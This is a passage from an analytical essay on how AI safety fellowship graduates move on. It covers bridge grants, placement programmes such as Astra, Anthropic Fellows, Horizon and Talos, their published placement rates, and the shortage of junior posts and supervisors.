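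Most of the $2.8 million was to go through Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka launched in 2026 to help donors fund projects together. Habryka selects evaluators, who read and rank the applications. Each donor decides which evaluators to trust and with how much money, and donors who want to fund the same project share the cost. Habryka expected the first round to give away $15 million to $25 million. Jaan Tallinn had offered $10 million if others matched it, and Dustin Moskovitz about $5 million.

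Applications for that round closed on August 23, with decisions planned for October 23 and payment within a month. Lightcone Commons has since decided on the grants and published a report. Individuals compete in the same pool as organisations, and their applications have only four required sections. Applicants can keep editing after they submit, which would let a fellow apply in February and add results in March.

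Quarterly rounds suit some fellows much better than others. If Lightcone Commons keeps to its first timetable, someone who applies by February 23, 2027, will hear in late April and get the money by late May. Someone who applies a few days later will hear in late July. When a reader complained that people might wait up to five months, Habryka replied that the average would be closer to two after the first round. He hopes to move to monthly rounds in early 2027, which would cut the average wait to two or three weeks. Donors can also give people they trust a budget to make grants at their own discretion between rounds, and Habryka eventually wants most successful applicants to get at least part of their money within a week or two.

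Funders of career changes have been reorganising too. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it would evaluate applications jointly with BlueDot for several weeks, while making the final decisions itself. This probably saved both organisations time, but it made applicants less likely to get two independent opinions. In March, BlueDot's *The Bridge* described a grant for people with a strong track record who were ready to leave their careers for AI safety, but BlueDot was still working out how to select them. BlueDot's Career Transition Grants now serve much the same purpose, and may be the same scheme renamed.

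Fellows who want to do a PhD or a postdoc have one fewer option. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, supported both through its *Fellowships*, but it is not taking applications in autumn 2026 and has not decided when it will resume.

### Working alone, six months at a time

A six-month grant gives a researcher much less than six months without worrying about money. If a decision and payment together take ten weeks, someone with 26 weeks of funding has to apply for renewal by week 16 to avoid a gap, with less than four months of work to show. They will then spend much of the remaining time waiting for an answer. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers acknowledged that grants often offered less financial security than a job, and came without health insurance, an office or administrative help.

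Funders could make grants longer, as the Long-Term Future Fund sometimes did when it gave several people a year's stipend and Kosoy two years'. But funders lose more money if a longer grant to someone unproven goes badly. For most new researchers, it might be better to give a six-month grant and promise a decision about the next six months by the end of month four. The researcher would still have to show results quickly, but would know whether the grant would be renewed two months before the money ran out.

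Longer grants would not protect researchers if donations had fallen by the time they needed to renew. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen if frontier labs lost roughly 80% of their value or revenue within two years. He suspects that donors such as Tallinn and Moskovitz hold much of their wealth in AI. An organisation with reserves could keep paying its staff for a while after a crash, but an independent researcher whose grant was about to end would have to find other work.

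For independent researchers, loneliness may be harder to fix than a lack of money. MATS fellows who spent their extension working remotely often felt cut off, even though they still had a mentor and a research manager, and an independent researcher may have neither. When winter 2023–24 fellows rated the parts of MATS, 38% chose mentorship as the most valuable, and half of the rest chose their fellow participants. A bridge grant doesn't pay for either. Still, 24% of the same cohort said that without MATS they would most likely have been doing alignment research with no mentor, and a grant would at least have let them do it full time.

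Grant recipients don't have to work alone. The Long-Term Future Fund gave four former MATS fellows $167,480, or about $42,000 each, to continue a joint project for six months. It gave another early-career researcher $45,000 to spend nine months working with Owain Evans, an established researcher, and others. Grants like these let fellows keep much of what they valued about the programme, but applicants have to find the collaborators or supervisor themselves, which is much easier in the last weeks of a fellowship than after everyone has left.

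### Legal trouble and a shortage of assessors

Parikh's experience suggests that some charities will avoid grants to individuals even when they like the applicants. Lightcone Commons tries to get around this by checking whether an individual's work counts as charitable. If it does, a nonprofit can act as the person's fiscal sponsor, receiving the donation and taking responsibility for how the person uses it. If it doesn't, donors who are willing to fund non-charitable work can still support the person through a company that signs a contract with them. The Transformative AI Fund still accepts applications from individuals, and Parikh understands that EA Funds is working on easier procedures for them.

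Sending grants to some countries is still difficult. Habryka warned applicants in India that it would be close to impossible to send them a grant. One applicant replied that India's restrictions on foreign donations don't apply to payments for services, and asked whether Lightcone Commons could hire him as a research contractor. Habryka thought this might be much easier and said he would look into it. If it works, it could help many international fellows who have to go home when their visas run out.

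The shortage of people to assess applications is a more serious objection. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving wrote that donors hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety over the next several years, but that only a tiny number of people could find and vet projects for them. It expected a new grantmaker to give away more than $30 million in the first year. At $40,000 each, that would be more than 750 grants, or about three every working day. A grantmaker with that much money to spend has good reason to prefer organisations that can use several million dollars at once.

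Coefficient Giving closed one of its open calls for proposals so that staff could spend more time looking for founders to start organisations it thinks are missing. Supporters of open applications think this is a mistake, because a funder that mostly looks for what it already wants will miss good ideas from elsewhere.

The writer Scott Alexander doubted that assessors were as scarce as Coefficient Giving claimed. He pointed out that another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, hires people, occasionally including him, for a month or two at a time, and that they give away millions using common sense. If they do this well, he argued, Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same. Coefficient Giving answered that its new staff would spend much of their time working out what the field lacks and finding people to provide it, which takes far longer than responding to applications. That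 is a reasonable defence of its priorities, but it also implies that a funder can give money away with fairly little staff time by responding to applications.

Parikh disagrees with Coefficient Giving about what the field lacks. He thinks it mainly needs people who notice and act on important things that others have overlooked, and that more hours spent on assessment would help less. His view supports funding unusual people with unusual plans, but it also means that hiring more staff to read applications might not identify them.

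Lightcone Commons brings in more assessors by paying part-time evaluators 2% of the money they direct. Evaluators need at least 40 to 50 hours to get started and another 20 to 30 hours each round. An evaluator who directs $1 million earns $20,000 whether the money goes to one organisation or to 25 individuals, but choosing 25 individuals takes much more reading. Evaluators don't have to read every application, and one from an unknown fellow could be among the easiest to skip.

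Fellowship programmes could do some of the assessment for funders. By the end of a fellowship, MATS has a research plan and a mentor's opinion for each fellow, plus a blind review for those who apply for the extension. If fellows agreed to share these with funders, an assessor could decide on a small grant much faster. But this would help only people who had already got into a programme, and open funds were meant to be available without that requirement.

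## The case for moving fellows straight into jobs: introductions, career fairs and placement staff

An employer assesses a fellow once and can then pay them for years, whereas a funder may have to assess the same person every six months. People who want fellows to move straight into jobs therefore think a programme should treat employment as the goal from the first week. A fellow who is ready for a job doesn't need an extension, even if it would produce another paper, and the programme could spend the money on someone else.

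Starting early matters because hiring is slow. Suppose it takes ten weeks to get from an application to a signed contract. A fellow in the Astra cohort that runs from September 2026 to February 2027 would have to apply before Christmas to avoid a gap, with little more than three months of research to show. Some fellows will be much stronger candidates in February than in December, so applying early suits people whose earlier work already strengthens their applications.

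Fellows also face a lot of competition. The forum essay *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes employers sorting through growing numbers of applications, some prepared by AI, while applicants may collectively spend thousands of hours applying for a single job. Placement support mostly helps by getting a hiring manager to consider a fellow properly.

### How support can lead to a hire

A mentor who has met a fellow every week for months can tell an employer how that person reacts when an experiment fails, which is hard to learn from an interview. Often the mentor is also the employer. For example, Aryan Bhatt worked with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, during the first Astra Fellowship. Bhatt then joined Redwood, where he runs a team and now mentors Astra fellows.

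When the mentor isn't hiring, someone else can make the introduction. Constellation's job advert *Talent Mobilization Program Manager* describes staff who learn what employers need, explain the options to fellows, introduce them to hiring organisations and coordinate the hand-off. The jobs fellows move into can be full-time, contract or advisory. A short contract may suit an employer who likes a fellow but isn't ready to offer a permanent job.

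Coaching helps people who don't yet know which jobs would suit them. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit that helps people move into technology policy, runs a nine-month online Career Accelerator. The program matches each participant with an experienced policy practitioner, and Horizon's staff give individual career advice (Horizon, 2026). A scientist who wants to work in Congress may need to learn how congressional offices hire and how to describe laboratory experience to them. A technical fellow applying to a mentor's team needs much less coaching.

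A placement team does some of all these things and also looks for candidates. The head of Constellation's team splits their time mainly between finding promising people and helping them into jobs, according to another job advert, *Talent Mobilization Lead*. Constellation advertised salaries of $130,000 to $200,000 for both jobs. The midpoint, $165,000, would cover the $8,400 monthly Astra stipend for just under 20 months. So a staff member who got 20 fellows hired a month sooner would save about a year of their own salary, if the fellows would otherwise have stayed on stipends. The team seems to be small, as Constellation lists two people under incubation, growth and talent mobilisation, and one of them works with founders and existing organisations.

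Fellows can also create their own jobs by starting an organisation. Constellation's incubation service helps founders with business operations, communications, hiring and fundraising. During the first Astra, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean worked with Daniel Kokotajlo on a scenario that became *AI 2027*, a forecast of how advanced AI might develop. Lifland and Dean say they co-founded the AI Futures Project afterwards. Four people from the project, including Lifland and Dean, now mentor Astra fellows, so new organisations can provide supervisors as well as jobs.

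### Career fairs

MATS and the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), a part-time online programme, both introduce fellows to employers at career fairs, but neither seems to have published how many hires followed. SPAR's May 2025 Demo Day combined presentations of more than 45 projects with a career fair attended by organisations such as METR and Constellation (SPAR, 2025). In its invitation to the December event, SPAR said that earlier projects had led to full-time job offers, but it didn't say how many or connect them to a fair.

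*AI Safety Career Fair & Builders Summit SF*, written by the event's organiser, gives the most detailed account of such an event, a fair held in San Francisco on July 24. Sixteen organisations took part. Six days earlier, about 65 people had attended a hackathon and produced 34 projects they could show to employers. At the fair, the average attendee found about three organisations they hadn't known about and wanted to pursue, and 56% reported new leads or connections.

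The organiser had also arranged for employers to hold private interviews after the fair, hoping to save weeks of emails, but none did. Employers wanted to assess candidates further through their own application systems, so even candidates who had a good conversation at the fair still had to fill in the ordinary application form. Ten organisations gave feedback, with an average rating of 3.74 out of 5. The organiser reported no hires.

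Fairs like this one may not do much for MATS fellows. The organiser was mainly trying to attract mid-career professionals and people who could run operations or communications, and chose not to cater to technical researchers. The organiser also concluded that fairs are less useful to employers who are already well known or who want people with a deep knowledge of AI safety. Many fellows want to work for those employers and can often meet them through a mentor.

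80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, has shown with its job board that hires can be counted. For its *Half-year update*, it surveyed 91 organisations and learned of around 181 new placements that it attributed to the board. Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, people who applied through the board made up about 21% of the top candidates. Employers may misremember where a candidate came from, but the organisers of a fair with 16 exhibitors could easily ask each exhibitor the same question six months later.

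Some events mainly lead to other programmes rather than to jobs. The Horizon Institute for Public Service and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, run a workshop where participants can meet hiring managers. According to Horizon's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026), many past participants went on to another Horizon or Foundation programme, which may well have been the right next step for them.

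### Astra's first cohort

Astra is the best-known attempt to build a fellowship around placement. Fellows spend five months at Constellation in Berkeley and receive a total stipend of $42,000, and those doing empirical research get up to $15,000 a month for compute. Constellation advertises that over 80% of the first cohort are "now working full-time in AI safety roles". It names seven of their employers, including Redwood Research, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute.

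That cohort was small and finished more than two years ago. Constellation originally announced plans for around 20 fellows between January 8 and April 1, 2024. If 20 people took part, "over 80%" means at least 17, and each person changes the rate by five percentage points. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support Astra Fellowship* records $617,000 for individuals in the programme, or about $31,000 each for 20 people.

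The word "now" is out of date too. Opportunity Desk (2025), a site that lists fellowships, repeated the claim on September 17, 2025, and Constellation was still using it to recruit for September 2026. The count could date from any time in the 17 months after the first cohort finished. It would be much better evidence for this approach if the 17 people found jobs within weeks than if they found them after a year on grants.

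In a forum post advertising the programme, bruce, writing for Constellation, worded the claim slightly differently, saying that 80% of the first cohort "landed" full-time AI safety roles after Astra. That could include people who got a job and later left it, whereas Constellation's usual wording covers only those in a job at the time of the count. Neither version gives the exact number of fellows, a definition of an AI safety role or any account of what the other fellows did. It is also unclear how many fellows already had an offer, or a job to return to, when they started.

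Most importantly, the first cohort probably didn't have the placement team that Constellation now promotes alongside this figure. When Constellation advertised for someone to lead the team, it described Astra as a fellowship it had run "previously". USC's *Berkeley Constellation Astra Fellowship Opportunity* (2025) lists dedicated help with finding a role among the highlights of the second Astra at its launch. The 80% is therefore better evidence for putting carefully chosen people in an office with possible employers than for hiring placement staff. Constellation has not published a rate for the second cohort, which started in January 2026 and could continue until the end of June.

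MATS would make a useful comparison because its winter cohort also started in Berkeley on January 8, 2024, and, according to a comment under *Apply to the Constellation Visiting Researcher Program*, Shlegeris, Ethan Perez, Evan Hubinger and Owain Evans were mentors in both programmes. If MATS and Constellation counted jobs on the same dates and in the same way, it would be easier to judge whether Astra's approach gets people hired faster. Both cohorts would have faced the same job market, though the programmes could still have attracted different people.

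Even Astra gives fellows more time for research before they get a job. The second cohort had a three-month main phase and a three-month extension. For the strategy and governance stream that began in September, Constellation invited applications from MATS alumni with less than about a year of full-time experience. It said the employers it hosts want strategic thinking and initiative, and that graduates of established programmes often don't have enough of either. If so, an introduction won't be enough for some fellows, and a second fellowship may help them more than a faster job search.

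### Fellowships run by employers

A company that runs its own fellowship doesn't need anyone to introduce it to the fellows. Anthropic's fellowship began as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. It now lasts four months, and Anthropic says more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025. The company's researchers suggest projects that fit its priorities, and fellows choose one and develop it with a mentor.

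By Anthropic's count, over 35% of fellows from past cohorts have joined the company to work full-time on AI safety. That would be about 70 people if it applied to all 200 fellows, though some may still be in the programme. The rate is lower than Astra's because it covers only one employer, but it probably represents several times as many jobs. The company can watch a fellow do research for four months before offering them a job, and the fellow finds out what working there is like.

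Anthropic also says it has supported "many more" fellows to work on safety elsewhere. This could mean that more fellows went to other organisations than joined Anthropic, or just that a good number went elsewhere. Without a figure, we can't calculate the programme's overall placement rate.

Anthropic's experience is also a reason to be careful with results from a small first cohort. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reports that more than 80% of the first cohort produced research papers. Anthropic now says that over 65% of all fellows have published work from the fellowship. Recent fellows have had less time to publish, and the two figures may not count the same things. But a rate based on about a dozen people can easily fall when a programme grows, and Astra's 80% could fall too.

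### Policy programmes that pay the first salary

Placement-led policy programmes go further and put fellows in a job before the employer has to pay them. The Horizon Fellowship funds people for one to two years in full-time posts in Congress, federal agencies and Washington think tanks, and helps match them with a host. Talos Network does something similar in Europe. Its fellows join an eight-week reading group and spend a week in Brussels meeting people who work on AI policy. Talos then pays for some of them to work at a think tank, government body or international organisation. The Centre for Future Generations, which hosts fellows, says in *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows* that these placements last four to six months.

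Policy employers often want experience that new entrants can only get from a job. Placing fellows with a host helps with this problem. The host gets an extra member of staff for free and can decide later whether to keep them. But a host that accepts free help wouldn't necessarily pay for it.

| Programme | Published rate | People covered | What the programme counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | Over 80% | First cohort, about 20 places planned | Full-time AI safety roles |
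| Anthropic Fellows | Over 35% | Past cohorts | Full-time AI safety work at Anthropic only |
| Talos | 70% (58 of 83) | Alumni, 2022 to 2025 | Roles contributing directly to advanced AI policy and safety |
| Horizon | Over 90% | Fellowship alumni | Full-time policy or government roles after the fellowship |

Each organisation counted its own fellows. The rate in Horizon (2026) covers people who had often spent a year or more in a full-time policy job, so it measures how many stayed in policy and government more than how many got in. It also includes jobs that may be unrelated to AI, since the fellowship covers biotechnology and other emerging technologies.

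Talos is the only one of the four to give both numbers behind its percentage. But Talos Network's *Support Talos AI policy placements* also mentions an alumni network of over 100 people, and if all of them had finished the fellowship, 58 would be less than 58% of the total. The difference may be people who finished too recently to count, but Talos doesn't explain it. It also doesn't say whether people on placements it is paying for count as having made the transition.

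In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of AI safety organisations suggested ways for people to improve their skills. Talos came second in the list of programmes they mentioned most, after BlueDot's courses and ahead of MATS. This is a good recommendation, but Talos is wrong to claim that an independent survey ranked it as the second-best source of AI policy talent in the world, because the list didn't rank where employers had found their staff.

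Paying for someone's first job is not obviously cheaper than paying for a research extension. A six-month junior placement costs Talos €20,000, but Talos expected to spend €2.5 million in 2026, or about €50,000 for each of the roughly 50 people its main fellowship trains a year. That figure overstates the cost of the fellowship alone because the budget also covers a new programme for senior professionals.

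Paying for other organisations' staff can also cause political trouble. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* objected to Horizon fellows working for members of Congress and the executive branch while a nonprofit paid their salaries. It counted nine in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and noted that many fellows later received permanent offers. Critics can see a placement that Horizon would count as a success as a donor buying influence. Similarly, Talos thinks some European institutions are reluctant to take people whose funding comes from a single American donor.

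### Who benefits from a direct route

Helping people into existing jobs favours research that employers already want to do. Five of the 11 mentors listed for Astra's empirical stream work at Redwood. In strategy and governance, 13 of the 34 work at Coefficient Giving, which has been trying to find more people to assess grants. A fellow who wants to join either organisation is in a good position, but someone with an unusual mathematical theory of alignment, like the one Vanessa Kosoy has worked on with support from the Long-Term Future Fund, would have few employers to meet.

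Constellation leaves some room for such people. In its *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream*, Constellation expects a small number of fellows to work on their own questions without a mentor, and fellows in both streams can get help to start an organisation. But it sets a high bar for independent fellows, so this route is for a few people who have already impressed someone.

Employer-run programmes can also draw people towards frontier labs. Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* gives the US stipend as $3,850 a week, or almost $16,700 a month. That is about twice what Astra pays and 2.4 times what MATS pays, so an applicant with offers from all three would need a strong reason to turn down Anthropic. Fellows spend four months working on a question that interests Anthropic and getting to know its researchers. They might reasonably see a job there as the natural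 next step. People who think the field needs more independent scrutiny of the labs will regard some of these hires as a loss.

Anthropic can fairly reply that most of its past fellows did not join the company, and that its fellows aim to publish their work, which other employers can then read. People who think the most useful safety research happens inside labs won't see a problem. But Constellation is itself linked to the labs' schemes. Its research staff support the Anthropic and OpenAI fellowships as well as Astra, and three of Astra's empirical mentors take part through those companies' programmes. Constellation can give fellows a wider choice by introducing them to other employers, and readers could better judge how well this works if Constellation published how many fellows went to each employer.

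A programme may also have a high placement rate mainly because it selects strong candidates. Constellation asks applicants to the empirical stream for at least two references, preferably including one from its own network, and puts them through a coding test, a referral check, work tests and an interview. Someone who passes all this could probably do well in an employer's hiring process without spending five months at Astra.

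Horizon's figures suggest how much selection could matter. Its fellowship has a placement rate of over 90%, but it also helps many people who never become fellows. According to a job advert, Mediabistro's *Program Director, Talent*, Horizon had supported over 1,000 people through events, advice and headhunting, which had led to "many dozens" of job moves. Even 100 moves would be at most one for every ten people. Selection can't explain the whole difference, because some of the 1,000 may only have attended an event, and a funded job helps more than an afternoon of advice. Still, introductions and coaching alone are unlikely to produce a rate close to 90%.

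One reply is that choosing people well is useful in itself. If ten employers each test the same 50 candidates, they carry out 500 assessments, while one programme they all trust could do it in 50. Constellation seems to be moving in this direction. Its *Talent Fellows / Contractors* advertises for people to review more than 10,000 applications and match the best candidates with safety organisations. This could save employers a lot of work, but it doesn't require a fellowship. If employers mostly value the screening, a few days of tests would provide it for much less than a $42,000 stipend.

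Placement programmes also pay some people to prepare for a job. Horizon's Career Accelerator offers career development grants of up to $100,000, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Program Director (Career Accelerator)* reports that the programme had approved 15. This seems sensible, since an introduction may be all that a ready candidate needs but won't much benefit someone who needs six months of training before they can compete for a post.

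A reader of the Talos fundraising post raised a more basic problem, asking whether Talos fellows reduce AI risk more than the people who would otherwise have been hired. If an employer has one vacancy and several good candidates, an introduction mostly changes who gets the job. The field gains if the fellow is better than the next candidate or starts much sooner, but it doesn't gain an extra researcher. One person at the San Francisco fair complained that there weren't enough roles for everyone in the room, and employers interviewed by MATS in late 2025 were short of senior people to supervise new staff. Placement staff can fill vacancies faster, but Constellation has to rely on its incubation service to add new ones, and on founders who can raise money and manage their staff.

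## The case that jobs and supervisors are what is scarce

Another six months of funding can make a fellow a stronger candidate, but it doesn't create a job. If employers can take on only a limited number of juniors each year, a fellow hired after an extension takes a post someone else would have had, and the fellows who miss out join next year's applicants. People who hold this view accept that extensions and grants help those who receive them, but would rather spend additional money on supervisors, founders or larger teams.

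Ryan Kidd of MATS reports in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that applications to mentor at MATS were growing by about 50% a year and applications to be a fellow even faster, while the number of working researchers was growing by only 25%. Over four years at those rates, applications would rise at least fivefold and the number of researchers about 2.4 times. Kidd describes much of the essay as "hot takes" and acknowledges a conflict of interest because he is a founder himself.

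### Why employers hire so few juniors

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. They were typically founders, team or programme leads, or people who did their organisation's hiring, and they came from frontier labs, nonprofits, safety companies, think tanks, government bodies and funders. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field and concentrated on technical research, so the governance findings rest on fewer conversations. Teichman calls the study a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and readers can't tell how many interviewees agreed with most of the findings.

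The interviewees complained most about a lack of senior people who could supervise. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality drops, even if there is money to hire more. An organisation that grows too quickly can overwhelm its senior staff. Employers therefore look for people who need little supervision and can set their own research direction, which usually means experienced researchers. They also become very wary of hiring mistakes, since they have no spare time for someone who turns out to need a lot of help.

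This is why interviewees cared so much about having worked with a candidate, or about a strong endorsement from a colleague they trusted. They thought they learned far more from this than from qualifications, interviews or even publications. If they are right, another six months in which a respected researcher sees how a fellow works could matter more than the paper the fellow produces during an extension.

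Some larger organisations had the opposite problem. They had people with time to supervise but could not get approval for more posts, and a donor can do little about that.

Frontier labs also fill many safety posts internally. Interviewees distinguished research on new safety methods from implementation, which means building those methods into products without making the models worse at coding or following instructions. Labs usually give implementation posts to their own engineers, who already know the company's systems. Fellows have a better chance at research posts, especially if they specialise in an area such as testing language models, but research is only part of a lab's safety work. This may help explain why some fellows struggled to get into labs after the spring 2024 extension.

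### What AI tools may do to junior posts

Interviewees expected AI to make employers more selective. Some lab teams said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and teams were starting to use AI agents that could build whole features on their own. Senior engineers got more out of these tools because they could spot and correct badly designed code. Juniors often accepted whatever the agent wrote, and someone then had to rewrite it. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years.

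MATS sorts researchers into three types. Iterators quickly run experiments within an existing line of research, Connectors come up with new ones, and Amplifiers manage projects and support other people's research. Employers still mostly wanted Iterators in late 2025, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. A fellow who spends a year's extension becoming a faster Iterator could finish just as demand begins to shift towards Connectors.

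These are predictions, and MATS has not formally checked how well its similar study from 2024 held up. When a reader asked, Teichman said the earlier findings still seemed broadly right and suggested looking again in two years.

Cybersecurity is a rough comparison from outside the field. According to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year* (2026), adverts with a senior title in the G7 countries grew 65% in the six months to March 2026. Those with a junior title grew 5.9%, after shrinking slightly in the previous six months. Over 90% of adverts had neither kind of title, so it is hard to say what happened to most posts that a junior could get, let alone whether AI was the cause.

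Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, which was hiring for several roles in 2026, already tests how well people work with AI. Candidates may use coding agents in every engineering interview, and the team expects most who don't use them to fail. Not every role requires research experience, so a junior who is very good with agents could do well there, although very few applicants reach the last round.

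### Longer trials and shorter ones

Both supporters and critics of extensions can cite the MATS interviews. Interviewees said that three months was often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who did well only under close supervision. A MATS extension is a good way to find out, because the mentor spends less time with the researcher.

An extension might also ease the shortage of supervisors. Suppose a senior researcher has eight hours a week for supervision. She can take on two juniors who need four hours each, or four who need two. If fellows learn during an extension to work with half as much help, employers can hire more of them without finding more senior researchers. If the extension only reveals which fellows were already independent, employers can choose better but still can't hire more people. The interviews don't show which of these happens.

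Other interviewees wanted four-week work trials, even though candidates would produce less research. They only needed to know whether someone could work well in their organisation, and thought short trials would let them screen four to five times as many people. But a twelve-week programme with 120 places could run only three rounds of trials, enough to screen 360 people. To screen at least four times as many people (480), supervisors, who are short of time, would also have to assess more people at once.

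Both groups could be right about their own vacancies. Four weeks may be enough to judge someone who will run experiments for a team with a clear plan, but probably not someone who will have to choose what to work on. If a fellow has an interested employer at the end of the main phase, a programme could fund a four-week trial first. This would cost about 15% as much as a six-month extension, and the fellow might not need further support.

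Interviewees also wanted technical fellows to practise on large shared codebases, where they would have to understand other people's code and coordinate changes. They recommended that governance fellows work in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks, because much of what people need to know about government is hard to learn from reading. They suggested teaching all fellows more about the field as a whole, including forecasting, the economics of compute and the assumptions behind different research agendas.

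None of these recommendations would directly create a job. Teichman asked what programmes like MATS could do better, so the answers were naturally mostly about fellows. But a funder who agrees with him that there are too few supervisors will find little in the study about how to get more, beyond training people who may eventually mentor others.

### A standard reference from every mentor

The easiest recommendation to carry out is for mentors to give each fellow a structured evaluation of their research taste (the ability to pick promising questions), speed, communication and independence. Employers learn little from ordinary academic references because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". They trust a known AI safety researcher more because they have some idea of that person's standards.

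Mentors may find it hard to judge these qualities separately. MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of the program's selection data, apparently by staff, examined mentors' ratings of fellows from several cohorts. The four parts of the rating were correlated, and a single measure of overall quality explained 60% to 70% of the variation. Mentors who are impressed by a fellow tend to score them highly on everything, which psychologists call a halo effect. An employer who receives four scores may therefore learn little more than whether the mentor liked the fellow's work.

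That would still be useful, since applications are a poor guide to how fellows will perform. In the same analysis, a coding test predicted who got into MATS but not how mentors later rated them. Applications as a whole explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort.

References from AI safety organisations predicted who got in better than other references did, but they were only modestly related to how mentors later rated the fellows. Most of that relationship disappeared once the analysis accounted for other information. These references may therefore be more reliable at helping applicants get in than at identifying the best people. Interviewees' confidence in references they trust could be partly misplaced, although a reference from someone who has supervised a fellow for months should be better than one from an acquaintance.

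A standard form would work better if mentors had to compare the fellow with others they had supervised and describe a decision the fellow made alone. Programmes should also keep the form separate from the endorsement for an extension, which mentors have a reason to give generously.

### How many applicants for each post

About 1,100 people worked full time at AI safety organisations in September 2025, about 600 of them on technical research. This rough estimate leaves out many academics and others who work on safety without calling it that. Technical fellowships alone may produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. If the organisations grow by 25% a year, the rate Kidd gives for researchers, they will add about 275 jobs, or one for every seven to nine graduates.

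That is probably too gloomy, because people also leave jobs, some fellows do two programmes in a year, and others have a degree or a job to return to. For *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026), Weronika Zurek analysed three years of listings on the 80,000 Hours job board. They work out at about 1,200 adverts a year from 540 organisations, and about 520 of those yearly adverts asked for research skills. That makes four or five technical fellows for each research advert, or about two for each advert of any kind. The true ratio could be better, because some adverts lead to several hires and many jobs never appear on the board.

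A few employers account for much of the hiring. The labs posted 645 of the adverts, 253 of them from Anthropic, and the UK AI Security Institute posted 215. The 53 nongovernmental organisations in the analysis posted 440 between them, an average of fewer than three a year each. A hiring freeze at the UK institute would remove about as many adverts as the loss of 26 average nonprofits. The labs asked for information security in nearly half of their adverts and for research in 37%. Many of their vacancies would therefore not suit a typical research fellow.

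Juniors seem to have the hardest time finding jobs. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026), an unsigned count of open posts at eight organisations on June 17, found that 6% of the 69 posts (about four) were open to people early in their careers. Another 46% had senior titles. Of the 11 adverts that gave a minimum for experience, about half required at least four years.

The sample is small, and *Coverage roster* shows that 51 of the posts were at three organisations: Goodfire, the Center for AI Safety and Apollo Research. The rules in *Method & limitations* (2026) also leave a title such as "Research Engineer" unclassified unless the advert gives more information, so roughly half of the posts were neither clearly junior nor clearly senior. Some of these would be within reach of a fellow who had worked as an engineer or done a PhD before the fellowship.

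Some employers leave junior training to fellowship programmes. Redwood Research's careers page, for instance, directs people who want a fellowship to MATS and Astra. This can make sense for one employer, but if most do it, fellowships will keep producing people whom few employers plan to train further.

### Shortages that more supervisors would not fix

In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, the forum essay based on 25 interviews, one organisation reports 670 applications for a single special projects post. One hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 people in each round who looked ready for the next stage, yet posts stayed empty for months. Seven of the candidates interviewed thought employers were too cautious, and described some that openly preferred leaving a post empty to risking a bad hire.

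Most of these candidates were well into their careers. Those trying to enter the field had 15 years of experience on average, and some were the kind of people who might manage others. One applied for a job running a small team and went through eight stages over eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Most of the candidates had come forward after reading an earlier article about hiring problems, so the essay may make the process look worse than it usually is. Employers also had reasons for caution. One found that people with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials.

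Still, people in the field say it lacks senior people and struggles to assess the ones who apply. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) adds that employers often say they would love to hire people with years or decades of experience, but may not advertise those jobs. A long career elsewhere may well qualify someone to plan projects, manage staff and deal with problems, even though it doesn't qualify them to judge a research direction. Hiring such people would leave researchers more time for the part of supervision that only they can do. Organisations that got better at hiring experienced outsiders could therefore add supervision without waiting years for juniors to become senior.

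The shortage of jobs is also less severe outside technical research. The 80,000 Hours survey of 38 leaders found that people with one to three years of relevant experience often needed only a BlueDot course or a fellowship to be ready for other posts. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that employers had trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who knew about AI. The job board listed more than 300 AI safety roles at the time. A grant that helps a fellow retrain for one of these jobs fills a gap, whereas another six months on the same technical project adds to the queue for research posts.

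Supervisors are easier to find for fellowships than for jobs. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) gives about 100 mentors for 120 fellows in each cohort, a higher ratio than in summer 2025. Kidd says the programme accepted only 27% of those who applied to mentor in winter 2026. It might therefore be able to expand if it lowered its standards for mentors a little. But mentors don't have to pay a MATS fellow. To employ the same person, they would need a budget and a plan for the next few years.

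### Can fellows create the missing posts?

The main reply to this view is that fellows create jobs themselves. MATS says that around 10% of its alumni have co-founded an AI safety organisation or research team, and it counts more than 30 of these from over 500 researchers. One of these organisations, Apollo Research, had 12 of the 69 open posts in the June count. If donors had decided in 2022 that the field had too many juniors and stopped funding MATS, some of those posts might not exist.

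Whether this is enough depends on how fast the new organisations grow. If 30 of them each advertised as many posts as the average nonprofit on the 80,000 Hours job board, they would offer about 83 a year. MATS plans to take at least 240 fellows a year, so its alumni's organisations could hire only about a third of them, even if they hired no one else.

At the same rate, 240 fellows would start about 14 more organisations each year, which would add another 40 adverts a year. After four years the total would be about 243, or one for every fellow MATS now trains. This estimate is favourable because it assumes that no organisation closes, counts new teams inside existing employers as separate nonprofits, and ignores that many adverts ask for senior candidates. MATS is also growing, and most fellows train elsewhere. MATS alumni could plausibly create enough jobs to offset the people the programme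 adds to the queue, but they are unlikely to clear the whole queue.

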